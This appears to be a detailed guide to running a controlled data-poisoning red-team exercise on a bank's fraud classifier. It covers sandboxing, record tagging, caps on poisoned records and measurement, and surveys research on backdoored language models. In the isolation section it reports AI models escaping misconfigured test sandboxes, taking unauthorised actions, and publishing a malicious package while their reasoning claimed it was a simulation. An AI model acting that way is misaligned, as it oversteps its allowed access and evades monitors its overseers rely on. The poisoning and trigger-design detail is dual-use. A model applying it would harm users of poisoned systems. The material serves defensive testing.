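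The test purchases may pass through an outside payment processor, and the training job may run on a cloud company's computers. The Commission requires the scope document to name the supplier of each outsourced system. The ECB recommends an early, confidential conversation with a trusted contact at the supplier. A few of the supplier's staff can join the control team, but the bank remains accountable for the test. A supplier can't consent on behalf of its other clients, so if the payment processor trains a fraud model on transactions from several banks, the planted purchases must stay out of that model's data. If the processor can't exclude them, the bank should drop the live purchases from the exercise.

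## Keeping planted data out of the production model

The bank's rules forbid any planted record from influencing a real payment, but the weekly training job will start on schedule even if someone forgets those rules. The exercise therefore needs technical barriers that still work after a mistake. They must stop anything from leaving the copy of the pipeline, where the red team uses harmful poison, and must include a filter that keeps the 20 test purchases mixed with real ones on the live system out of training. Published guidance covers only some of these barriers, and the rest are ordinary engineering.

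### Five barriers around the copy

*Separate storage and credentials* keep a program running on the copy from touching live data. OWASP recommends storing training data, test data and model parameters in separate areas, each open only to the people who work directly with its contents. According to NVIDIA's AI red team, the phases of a pipeline depend on each other so closely that a break-in at one probably affects others, and different access levels for each phase can stop an incident from spreading.

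At the bank, data should move only from the live system to the copy. A job on the live system exports the 53 days of transactions, about 4.2 million records, and no account on the copy can log in to live storage. Anyone who works on both sides needs two logins, because otherwise a script started in the wrong window would run with live permissions. The engineers should also take a few minutes to check which tools require a login. NVIDIA's team warned that MLflow, a program for tracking training runs and models, had no authentication by default, though newer versions may differ.

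The copy of the pipeline should have its own model registry, and the live service should have no login for it. A registry is the store from which a service fetches its models, often by loading whichever version carries a label such as "latest". If both pipelines shared one registry, a single wrong label could cause the live service to use a poisoned model on real payments.

*A block on promotion* stops the live service from loading a poisoned model that reaches the live registry anyway. The bank can't rely on its usual quality tests to catch one, because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out. The block should depend on where the model came from. OWASP suggests recording a checksum of the approved weights after training and comparing it before deployment. A checksum is a short value computed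 from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes it. The live service would then load only models whose checksums the live training job had recorded. A list of forbidden models would be weaker, because saving a poisoned model in another format would give it a new checksum.

The red team must not be able to lift this block. OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying the settings that shape an AI agent's behaviour, and the same division suits a fraud model. The control team should test the engineer's account before lending it to the red team, because its permissions can be wider than they look. The IBM team swapped the model by getting in through the storage behind the training platform, so the block has to protect the stored files and the list of checksums as well as the button that releases a model.

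*No outbound network access* means that nothing on the copy can connect to the internet or to the bank's live systems. It is easy to forget the live systems, but a copied alert program might page the real analyst on duty, and a copied training job might send its finished model to the live registry. Training jobs often download software libraries when they start, so the engineers have to put those libraries on the copy beforehand. Otherwise, someone will probably open the connection briefly on the first day to download them.

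*Automatic expiry* protects against forgetting. The copy's accounts, storage and computers should each have an end date that takes effect unless the control team extends it. On the live system, the red team's permissions should also expire automatically, but the filter has to outlast their accounts, so it should stay on, like any protection, until somebody deliberately removes it. If one setting ended the whole exercise on day 35, it would switch off the filter while planted purchases were still in the data.

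### Tests that were less isolated than their designers believed

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice machine, rather than poison data. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all the tests. In the most serious case, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

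The incidents also took a long time to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three in July, after a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts from runs with internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

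A bank's fraud classifier can't look for a way out, so this exact failure is unlikely in its exercise. But the bank could make the same configuration mistake and be just as unaware of it. The control team should test whether the copy is offline rather than rely on the plan's description. A program on the copy should try to reach two of the bank's own servers, one on the internet and one on the live network, and the team should confirm that both attempts fail. It should repeat the test every day, since an engineer may change a network setting during the exercise. If a contractor builds the copy, the bank should still run the test itself.

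The check should use evidence from outside the test environment, such as the firewall's log. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning contained repeated claims that everything was a simulation.

Some tests need an internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the same models internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Testers who need the internet should therefore allow connections only to named addresses.

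### A model that can act needs its own sandbox

The bank's classifier takes in a payment and returns a score, whereas a coding agent writes programs and can run commands on a computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that another team at Microsoft altered a model directly, without retraining it, so that an agent would execute an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. This technique doesn't involve poisoned data, but the danger to the tester is similar.

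Suppose the bank ran a poisoning exercise on a coding agent that its engineers use. A separate registry would keep the poisoned agent out of production, but the red team would still have to run it to measure the effect of the poisoning. While running, the agent could use any file, password or connection on the test machine. It might damage the clean data that the team needs for comparison, or change the list of planted records.

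The agent therefore needs a sandbox, a closed environment inside the copy with nothing valuable in it. The bank could start a fresh virtual machine for every run, fill it with invented files and delete it afterwards. An email tool in the sandbox would write messages to a log instead of sending them. Only that log and the scores would leave the sandbox, as plain text that another machine reads but doesn't execute. The bank would keep these limits even after many uneventful runs, because a backdoored agent may behave well until the trigger appears.

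Even an ordinary classifier can carry some of this risk through its file format. Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, can run code when a program loads the file. NVIDIA's team suggests allowing pickle files only in development and converting production models to a format such as ONNX, which is less prone to the problem.

### How planted data escapes

The barriers around the copy don't contain the 20 purchases on the live system, which other programs start copying as soon as they arrive. Planted data can also leave either system in a form nobody recognises as data, such as a model's scores.

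A *feature store* holds inputs that programs compute in advance, such as the average sale at each shop, so that several models can share them. Suppose the test shop had 180 real purchases in the past 25 days, averaging €40, and the red team adds 20 purchases of €100 each. The average rises to €46 and stays there even if the filter removes all 20 purchases from the training table. The live model also uses that average to score the shop's real customers, so the planted records would influence real payments even if no model were trained on them. The simplest remedy is to use a shop with no other customers. Otherwise, the program that computes the averages needs a filter too.

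A *cache* is a temporary copy of data that saves a program from fetching the data again. If the training job reads a table cached on Wednesday, that table may include a purchase that the control team didn't add to the filter until Thursday. The filter should therefore run last, on the exact file the training job is about to read.

*Backups* last longer than the exercise. If the bank keeps each one for 90 days, restoring a damaged table can bring back a planted purchase from day 35 as late as day 125. The weekly job would ignore the purchase because its date is outside the 25-day window, but a colleague who builds a yearly model from the restored table would include it. The control team has to keep its list of planted records for at least as long as any backup contains them.

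If scheduled retraining starts after the filter has crashed, it produces a poisoned model. The bank can make the job wait for a success message from the filter that includes the number of records removed. Once the red team has made all its purchases, and while all of them are still in the window, that number should be exactly 20. If it is 19, training stops and last week's model stays in service. The cause may be harmless, such as an analyst deleting a suspicious purchase, but using a slightly outdated model is still better than finding out a week later that the new one was poisoned. The count also confirms that the purchases would have reached the training data.

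*User feedback* creates records that the red team didn't plant. Suppose an analyst notices the strange purchases and marks everything at that shop as fraud, including real customers' purchases. The filter removes the 20 test purchases but leaves the false labels on the real ones. A parallel training run has a similar problem if analysts can see the second model's alerts, because their decisions on those alerts become labels for the live model. Similarly, users' ratings of a poisoned test chatbot could enter the next round of training. The control team needs to see which labels people change during the exercise, and the test model's output should go to people who don't label live data.

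*Training a model on another model's outputs* is the hardest route to trace. The bank might train a smaller, faster model to imitate the scores of its main one. If those scores came from a poisoned model, its fault could pass to the smaller model even though none of the planted records appeared in the training data, so a search for those records would find nothing. The same problem arises when developers train an agent on recordings of another agent's work. The bank should treat every score from a poisoned model like a planted record and keep it on the copy.

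### The manifest and its tags

For each planted record, the manifest lists the transaction number, the time, the person responsible and the likely locations of copies. If the red team edited an existing record, the manifest also keeps the original values. The red team reports each change before making it, so that a computer crash can't leave a planted record unlisted. For a purchase, it reports the card, shop and amount first and adds the transaction number afterwards.

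A visible mark on the records themselves, such as amounts that all end in 13 cents, would be simpler, but the model could learn it. If the planted records were all labelled genuine, a model might start to treat payments ending in 13 cents as safe, much as the digit classifier in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues learned to associate a white patch with the number 7. The red team would then be measuring the effect of its own mark, and on a live system it would have created a backdoor by accident. An observant analyst could also spot the pattern and find all the records at once, even if none of the bank's checks had worked. A real attacker who learned of the mark could copy it, so that investigators mistook the attack for part of the exercise.

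A keyed cryptographic tag avoids these problems. For each planted transaction, the control team puts the transaction number and a secret key into a standard function called HMAC, which returns a random-looking tag that nobody can produce without the key. The team stores the tags in a separate table, outside the model's input features. The filter then computes the tag for every transaction in the training file and removes those whose tags are in the table.

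The key also hides which records are on the list. With an ordinary checksum, anyone who could read the table of tags could compute the checksums of all 2,000,000 transaction numbers in seconds and see which ones matched. A key-management service can compute the tags for the filter on request, so the filter's operators don't need to see the key. The red team doesn't need it either, and if only the control team can issue tags, a dishonest tester can't later add an unauthorised change to the list.

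The tag table should be stored separately from the transactions. Many training programs use every column of a table by default, so a tag column in the transaction table could accidentally become a feature. A data engineer who reads the training code will still find the filter, but the control team can describe it there as a general exclusion list, which is true but reveals little.

A tag computed from the transaction number alone still matches after the red team edits another field or a program rounds the amount, provided that the number never changes. A tag computed from the whole record would stop matching after either change, so the control team can store one as a second tag to learn whether the record has been altered.

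Every evening, the control team should compare the manifest with all payments on the test cards. A payment that appears only in the bank's data may mean that a tester forgot to report it or that somebody has stolen the card number. Later in the exercise, the manifest also helps the team delete the planted data and tell a real attack from a simulated one.

### Data lineage and the rehearsal record

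Tags can't be used to trace a planted purchase's influence on an average, because the average has no transaction number. To trace that influence, the control team needs data lineage, a record of which programs produced each dataset and what data they used. The team can follow the lineage from the transaction table to the shop averages, the backups, the extracts for other departments and every model trained on any of them. Lineage usually tracks whole tables, so the team can use it to identify which datasets to check but not which rows. It also tends to miss manual copies, such as a spreadsheet exported for a meeting.

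The control team can check both the lineage and the barriers with a rehearsal record, a single harmless purchase that it makes before the red team starts. At the bank, the rehearsal could go like this:

1. Using the lineage, the team writes down every place where the purchase should appear and every place where it should not.
2. One member spends €7.43 at the test shop with a test card and enters the purchase in the manifest.
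3. The next morning, the team looks for the purchase in each listed place. It recalculates the shop average with and without the purchase to see whether the stored figure includes it.
4. Before the weekly training run, the team confirms that the filter has removed exactly one record. On the copy, it also takes away the filter's access to the key and checks that training refuses to start.
5. The team tries to promote a clean dummy model from the copy, to open an outside connection, and to log in with an account that has just expired. Each attempt should fail.

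The team should write down its expectations first because a surprising result is otherwise easy to explain away. If the purchase turns up in a marketing extract that the lineage didn't mention, the bank has found an undocumented path for planted data with only one stray record in 2,000,000. The dummy model in the last step has to be clean, to limit the harm if the block fails and the live service loads it.

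A successful rehearsal is weaker evidence than a failed one. Some jobs run only once a month, so the team should wait that long before relying on the result. A single record can also miss a route by chance. If another department takes a random 1% sample of transactions, the sample has a 1% chance of including the rehearsal purchase but about an 18% chance of including at least one of the red team's 20 purchases. The team should also ask the departments that use transaction data what they copy, under a routine pretext if the exercise is secret. It should rehearse again whenever engineers change the pipeline.

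### A precedent from the open web

The early study *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* showed that researchers can prove access to live training data without delivering any poison. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that hundreds of earlier papers had studied the effects of poisoning by assuming an attacker could alter the training data, and they examined whether that assumption was true.

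Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to change what later users download. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images. Researchers had already poisoned models with similar or smaller shares.

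To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests for a year, starting in August 2022. About 15 million requests arrived each month, but some came from web crawlers and other visitors who were not downloading a dataset. The researchers therefore counted a visitor as a dataset user only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. Even with this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

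The server answered every image request with the standard "not found" reply, so downloaders got no more than they could expect from a dead domain. Each domain's home page explained the study, gave a contact address and offered to return the domain to any owner who had let it lapse by mistake, but nobody wrote. The server stored visitors' network addresses in scrambled form, and the institution's ethics board classed the study as exempt from full review.

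Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of poison only on their own computers. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of their attempts, the model misclassified the image they had chosen. The bank plans to use the same division between live access and a private copy. In both cases, a logged request shows that someone asked for a picture, but not that the picture would have passed the downloader's own filters and reached a model.

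Carlini and colleagues were stricter still with Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that many developers use for training. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot can remain in it even if a volunteer removes it from the website minutes later. Making bad edits and timing their removal would have been the most accurate test, but the researchers considered that unethical, so they studied 18 months of public edit history. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, before allowing for defences such as limits on how fast one person can edit. Unlike the Linux experiment, the study gave volunteers no bad contributions to review.

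The researchers reported their findings to the maintainers of all ten datasets and to Wikipedia. By the time the revised paper was published in 2024, six of the datasets had added image checksums, which let downloaders discard any image that has changed. The researchers also added an optional checksum check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they received. However, three large datasets released after the study first came out still had no checksums.

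The checksums also reject many harmless changes. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues downloaded a dataset of 3.3 million images again. They found 2.9 million still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A bank that identified its planted records by checksums of their full contents could likewise lose track of them if it changed how it stores amounts.

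## Which modifications the red team may make

The barriers around the copy, which are meant to keep a poisoned model away from customers, can fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's did in its cybersecurity tests. The bank can limit the damage from such a failure by restricting what the red team plants. If the planted fault activates only on an input that never occurs in real use, a poisoned model that was accidentally put into service would still handle customers' payments much as usual.

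The bank therefore needs written rules on which records the red team may plant without separate approval. These records look ordinary and should be unable to hurt anyone. The red team would need the control team's separate approval to use poison aimed at a real chain of petrol stations, and could use it only on the copy.

### Five written conditions

Researchers have set similar limits for attacks that change an input to fool a trained model. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) ask the designer of such an attack to state which changes are available, what meaning they must preserve, which automatic clean-up they must withstand, and whether the result would look realistic to a person. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) list seven properties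 of an inconspicuous change to a record in a table. The bank can adapt these ideas to training records, but it has to add its own limits on the number of records and their effect.

The N training records include a set P of n planted records. Each planted record p is modelled on a real record r.

| Condition | Notation | Limit at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The record is valid and plausible | V(p) = 1 and H(p) = 1 | Every planted record |
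| It is close to a real record | k(p, r) ≤ K and s(p, r) ≤ S | K = 2 fields, S = 0.1 |
| The plan states all label changes | w = W | W = 200 |
| The number of records has a cap | n ≤ A and n/N ≤ B | A = 200, B = 0.01% |
| Real use cannot trigger the effect | T ∩ U = ∅ | No exceptions |

V(p) is 1 if the record passes every automatic check and 0 if it fails one. The checks should cover relationships between fields as well as single values. He et al. give the example of a person's age and age group, which have to change together. At the bank, an amount in dollars has to match the amount in euros at that day's exchange rate. H(p) is 1 if a human reviewer finds the record believable.

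The second condition uses two measures of distance. The first, k(p, r), is the number of fields in which the planted record differs from the real one, leaving aside the label and identifiers such as the transaction number. The second, s(p, r), is the largest change in any numerical field after each change is divided by that field's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values vary. If the standard deviation of payment amounts is €60, a limit of 0.1 allows a change of up to €6. The division lets the bank use one limit for fields that vary by very different amounts. Adding €5 to a payment is a small change, but adding 5 to the number of payments made with the card in the past hour is a large one, because that number rarely varies by more than one or two. A merchant code is a category with no meaningful size, so changing it counts only as one changed field.

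In the third condition, w is the number of planted records with a label that the bank's normal process would not have given them, and W is the number the plan allows. In the fourth, A is the cap on the count and B is the cap on the share.

In the last condition, U is the set of inputs that occur in real use. T is the set of inputs on which the planted records change the model's decision, beyond the differences that two training runs on identical data would show. The symbol ∩ stands for the overlap between the two sets, and ∅ means that the overlap is empty. The red team chooses the trigger but can't control exactly what the model learns, so T may be larger than intended. The control team can check the first four conditions before training, but it can fully test the fifth only on a trained model.

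These limits also make the test weaker. A study by He and colleagues found that less conspicuous attacks on tabular data tended to be less effective. Even if the red team fails to poison the model within the limits, an attacker who ignores them might succeed.

### Looking harmless and being harmless

The conditions on plausibility and distance make the test realistic, since they mainly concern how a record looks to a reviewer. The condition on the trigger makes the test safe, since it concerns what the record does to the model. A record can look wrong and do no harm, like a payment dated 31 February that the intake rejects, or it can pass every reviewer and still damage the model, as a clean-label poison can.

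Clarke and colleagues, who strengthened a backdoor in a digit classifier by adding clean images, also tested poison that no reviewer would recognise. They instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, all lists of integers. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was called Michael.

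The 5,000 poisoned lists took effect only after Clarke and colleagues mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, which cut the poisoned share of the data from 100% to less than 5%. The resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. Even 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. A tester who trained a model only on the poisoned lists might therefore have concluded that they were harmless.

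Clarke and colleagues propose a simple formula for how much of the hidden trait appears when the trigger is present:

strength = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m))

Here n is the number of poisoned examples and m is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants describe how hard it is to make the model link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). Under the formula's assumption that a is much smaller than c, a model that has seen only poisoned lists links German to lists of numbers in general. That link has no visible effect when somebody asks for a short story. The clean lists rule out the task as the explanation for the German and leave the name Michael as the best remaining one.

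With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives a strength of 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. However much clean data is added, the number of poisoned examples, n, limits the strength to at most 1/(1 + c/n), which is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples and 25% for 500. The bank can't use these constants to predict its own results because they aren't measurements.

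The effect also depended on the poisoned examples having a feature that the clean ones lacked. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the data, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried. A merchant code that appears only in planted records is this kind of feature, and the bank's genuine payments, which lack the code, could provide the contrast. If the red team tested its records on a sample of 20,000 payments and saw no effect, it would therefore have little evidence about the full 2,000,000.

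The experiments used poison made for the purpose and covered only two small language models and a small image classifier. The training algorithm also mattered, since a simpler one produced no German answers. A fraud classifier may behave differently, but the bank can find out with little extra work by always testing on the full mixture.

Screening the records is no substitute for that test. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that training data that had passed a safety monitor still made a research model misaligned.

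### What a harmless payload can test

The payload of an attack is the part that does the damage. Antivirus testing has a well-known harmless substitute for a real payload, the EICAR test file, a 68-byte program that contains no virus code and only prints a short message. Antivirus makers have agreed that their products should react to it as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. With the test file, a company can check that its scanner is running, or set off an alert to see whether its staff follow the procedure.

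The bank could create a similar record for its own pipeline, such as a payment dated 31 February. The bank could agree with the engineers who maintain the intake checks that this payment must always fail, then send it through the copied checks before each test. If the payment reached the training table, the team would know that somebody had switched off a check or copied it wrongly.

The analogy has limits, partly because detecting even the original file proves less than people may assume. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018), from the anti-malware testing standards body AMTSO, describes the file as a way to check that security software is installed and active. A scanner that recognises it could still miss a new virus. In a conference paper on the file, Abrams (1999) warned that people who used it for other purposes could deceive themselves about what they were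 learning. Most scanners ignored the file's test string if anything came before it, while one reacted to just the first 30 characters. Poison detectors have no agreed test record, so the bank's 31 February payment would test only the rule the bank wrote for it.

The EICAR file is also harmless because it does nothing, but a training record that does nothing can't show whether poison would change the model. To test that, the red team has to try to change the model's behavior. With a language model, it can choose a harmless change, such as answering in German. A fraud classifier has only two outputs, and the wrong one always costs somebody money if the payment is real. In the bank's exercise, the red team therefore has to use a trigger that real payments won't contain.

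A harmless payload can still cause trouble when people react to it, so the control team has to plan for damage by the blue team. Grooten (2018), in *Throwback Thursday*, notes that some uses of the EICAR file have been harmful because it reliably sets off an alert. EICAR has also received many emails from users who couldn't delete the file because their scanner had locked it.

### How many records are few enough

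The largest experiment on this subject suggests capping planted records at a fixed number rather than a percentage of the data, even though one might expect clean data to dilute the poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens, or word pieces, per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text to train the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that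 amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' responses to 300 prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

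Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The number 250 comes from tests of one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which is convenient to study because researchers can measure it without further training. Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

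Later work has found very different thresholds. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's command, and also carried out the training that follows pretraining. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the earlier study, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. *SilentCall* (2026), which covers 161 fine-tuning runs on hidden misuse of software tools, found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. But in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), about 23 examples were enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer were enough for one with 7 billion.

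These are all language models. Research on tabular data usually reports the share of records poisoned instead. *CatBack* (2025) describes near-perfect attacks on five standard datasets under limits such as poisoning 1% of the records, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The attacks in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) also succeeded against XGBoost, which uses decision trees, a type of model that financial firms often prefer. The share of poisoned records needed could vary at least twentyfold depending on which field contained the trigger, so the bank can't look up a safe number for its own classifier.

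A percentage alone is a poor cap because the number of records it allows grows with the dataset. At 0.01%, the red team may plant 200 records among 2,000,000. If the bank later ran the same exercise on a yearly model trained on 29.2 million payments, the red team could plant 2,920. If the effect depends mostly on the count, the extra clean data wouldn't make those 2,920 records any safer, and the experiments by Clarke and colleagues suggest it could even make them more effective.

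Limiting only the number of poisoned records isn't enough for small datasets. In a pilot with 20,000 payments, 200 records would make up 1% of the data and could distort the model's ordinary behaviour. A high proportion of clean data can also sometimes prevent poison from working. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment on training from human preferences in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a general backdoor. The bank should therefore apply whichever limit, count or percentage, allows fewer records. For the pilot, a 0.01% limit would allow two records, which is probably too few to test anything, so the bank would need a larger dataset or a separately approved limit.

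The plan should also state a separate limit for each label, since 200 records labelled fraud would make up about 2% of the fraud cases.

The plan should also define what counts as a planted record. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), a study of models that classify molecules, distinguishes the poisoned records an attacker tries to add from those that pass the validity checks and reach training. If the bank's red team submits 200 records and the copied intake rejects 50, all 200 should count toward the cap, because a rejected record may remain in a log or a backup. When the team reports the effect on the model, it should use the 150 that reached training.

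The cap of 200 records keeps the list short enough to check and clean up, and it prevents the red team from adding records until something happens. This research does not show that 200 records are too few to do harm.

### The 200-record design

Suppose the bank identifies merchants by four-digit codes, and one correctly formatted code, 4471, belongs to no merchant. The red team adds 200 invented payments with this code to the copy of the pipeline. They resemble past frauds but are labeled "genuine". If the backdoor works, the model will tend to approve fraudulent payments with code 4471 and treat all other payments as before.

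Each planted payment differs from a real fraud in at most the merchant code and the amount, and the amount changes by no more than €6. The 200 wrong labels match the number in the plan. Using them assumes the live test showed that the lent engineer's account could change labels. If it couldn't, W would be zero and the team would have to use clean-label records.

The bank's own rules limited the live test to 20 purchases, but an attacker wouldn't have to follow that limit. Before using 200 records on the copy, the control team should confirm that no control on the live system, such as a daily limit on edits, would have stopped an engineer's account from making that many changes.

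The team can spread the records over the first 25 days of the replayed history, at eight a day. As the training window moves forward, the five weekly models learn from 200, 144, 88, 32 and none of them. If the bank trains every model from scratch, the last one should behave like its comparison model. If it doesn't, the records may still be affecting it through a derived table.

A search of past payments isn't enough to show that code 4471 never occurs. The 53 stored days contain about 4.2 million payments. If the code appeared in one payment in 1.4 million, the search would still have a 5% chance of finding none, yet the live system would receive such a payment about every two and a half weeks. The person responsible for merchant codes, who would have to know about the exercise, should therefore reserve 4471 until the bank has deleted every model trained on the planted records. That person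 should also confirm that no program uses 4471 as a default when the real code is missing.

The unused code makes the test safer but less realistic. Pleiter and colleagues point out that trigger values outside a field's normal range won't appear by accident, but that anyone inspecting the data can easily spot them and some fields don't accept them. An analyst who looked up 4471 would find no merchant. If the copied checks reject the records for that reason, the bank learns that this check works, but a real attacker would probably have used an ordinary code.

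#### Why real merchants may still be affected

The planted records can change how the model treats other merchants, even if no real payment carries code 4471. This spill-over would break the fifth condition.

The model trains on every field of a planted record, and it may learn from the wrong one. If most of the 200 payments are online purchases made at about 3 a.m., the model may learn that such purchases are usually genuine, whatever the merchant. The training program can also make the trigger too broad, because many programs combine rare categories into a single group called "other". If code 4471 ended up in that group, the model couldn't distinguish it from hundreds of small real merchants, and real payments would contain the trigger every day.

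Experiments with language models show that a learned trigger can be broader than the planted one. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name as a trigger. The attack succeeded 92.0% of the time with paths the agent had never seen in training and 92.2% of the time with paths from the poisoned documents. The researchers wanted the trigger to cover a whole family of paths, but the model generalised to the new ones by itself.

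Clarke and colleagues found a weaker form of the effect. They trained a model on examples of cheating under a particular instruction, mixed with clean examples. Under that instruction, up to 15.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A similar instruction that neither appeared in training nor described cheating raised the rate to as much as 10.7%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. In *ToxScreen* (2026), most successful backdoors stayed inactive without their trigger. The exceptions were backdoors that made models of 8 and 12 billion parameters stop refusing harmful requests. These models complied with 23% to 45% of such requests even without the trigger.

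The bank's overall catch rate could hide this kind of damage. Suppose the "other" group accounts for 8 of the 400 daily frauds. If the catch rate for that group fell from 90% to 40%, the model would miss four more frauds a day, too few to stand out from the normal daily variation in the overall rate. The bank therefore has to measure spill-over separately for groups of real merchants, against the comparison model.

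### Who checks the records

The red team proposes the records, but it shouldn't approve them. The copied intake checks can test validity automatically. A modeller on the control team can calculate the distances and count the wrong labels, and the control team lead can compare the number of records with the manifest. After training, the modeller tests for spill-over.

A person has to judge whether a modification is plausible. Pierazzi and colleagues note that automatic checks for plausibility are difficult and that earlier researchers often asked experts in the field to judge. *DroidBreaker* (2026), on attacks against detectors of malicious Android apps, drops plausibility as a strict requirement, partly because nobody had validated the idea empirically. At the bank, where nobody reads 80,000 payments a day, a real attacker might not need believable records either. The bank should still assess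 plausibility if it wants to know whether an analyst could have spotted the records.

The red team can use a small blind test to check whether its planted payments look ordinary. The modeller mixes 10 planted payments with 90 real ones, some fraudulent and some genuine, removes the customers' identities, and asks an experienced analyst to pick the 10 strangest. An analyst choosing at random would pick one planted payment on average. If six or seven of the choices are planted, the planted payments don't look ordinary. The analyst has to come from outside the blue team and keep the test confidential.

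Some records will be borderline. If a limit is numerical, the bank can apply it exactly. A payment whose amount has changed by 0.11 standard deviations fails, and the red team can correct and resubmit it.

Judgements about a record's appearance and its effect need different rules because mistakes about them have different consequences. If the reviewer is unsure whether a payment looks believable, the control team can accept it and note the doubt in the manifest, since a mistake would at worst make the test less realistic. If anyone is unsure whether a real payment could set off the trigger, the record stays out until the control team has resolved the doubt. Two members of that team should consider the question separately, and either can exclude the record.

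The control team should make these decisions before training begins, because once it knows the results, it would be tempted to drop the records that spoiled them. If more than a few of the 200 records are borderline, the condition is probably unclear, and the team should rewrite it and have the plan approved again.

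## Measuring whether the poison worked and whether anyone noticed

Once the control team has approved the planted records, the bank can use the copy of the pipeline to measure how the poison affects a model, and the live test to find out whether anyone notices planted records.

### Comparing groups of models

Suppose a model trained with the 200 planted payments catches 89.6% of fraud, while a comparison model, trained the same way without them, catches 90.1%. The poison may not have caused the difference. Training programs make random choices, such as what order to read the records in, and a number called the random seed determines those choices. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds could differ by as much.

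The bank should therefore train several models, say five with the planted records and five without, and vary only the seed within each group. A single pair of models with a shared seed is not enough. Even if both groups use the same seeds, chance differences remain, because adding 200 records can change the shuffled order of all the others.

The spread among the comparison models shows how much ordinary training varies. If the planted records had no effect, any five of the ten models would be equally likely to have the five lowest catch rates. There are 252 ways to choose five models from ten, so the five poisoned models would have a 1 in 252 chance (0.4%) of all coming last. With three models of each kind, the chance would be 1 in 20. If the training program makes no random choices, the bank can create some variation by leaving out a different random 1% of the genuine payments each time,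 with the same omissions in both groups.

All ten models then score the payments from the seven days after the training window, which include 2,800 frauds. To test the backdoor, the team copies these frauds, changes the merchant code on the copies to 4471, and has the models score them too. Because the test frauds are newer than the ones the planted records imitate, a model can't succeed just by memorising those records. The 53 stored days include a test week for each of the first four weekly windows. The fifth window, which should show that the poison's influence has ended, needs another week of data.

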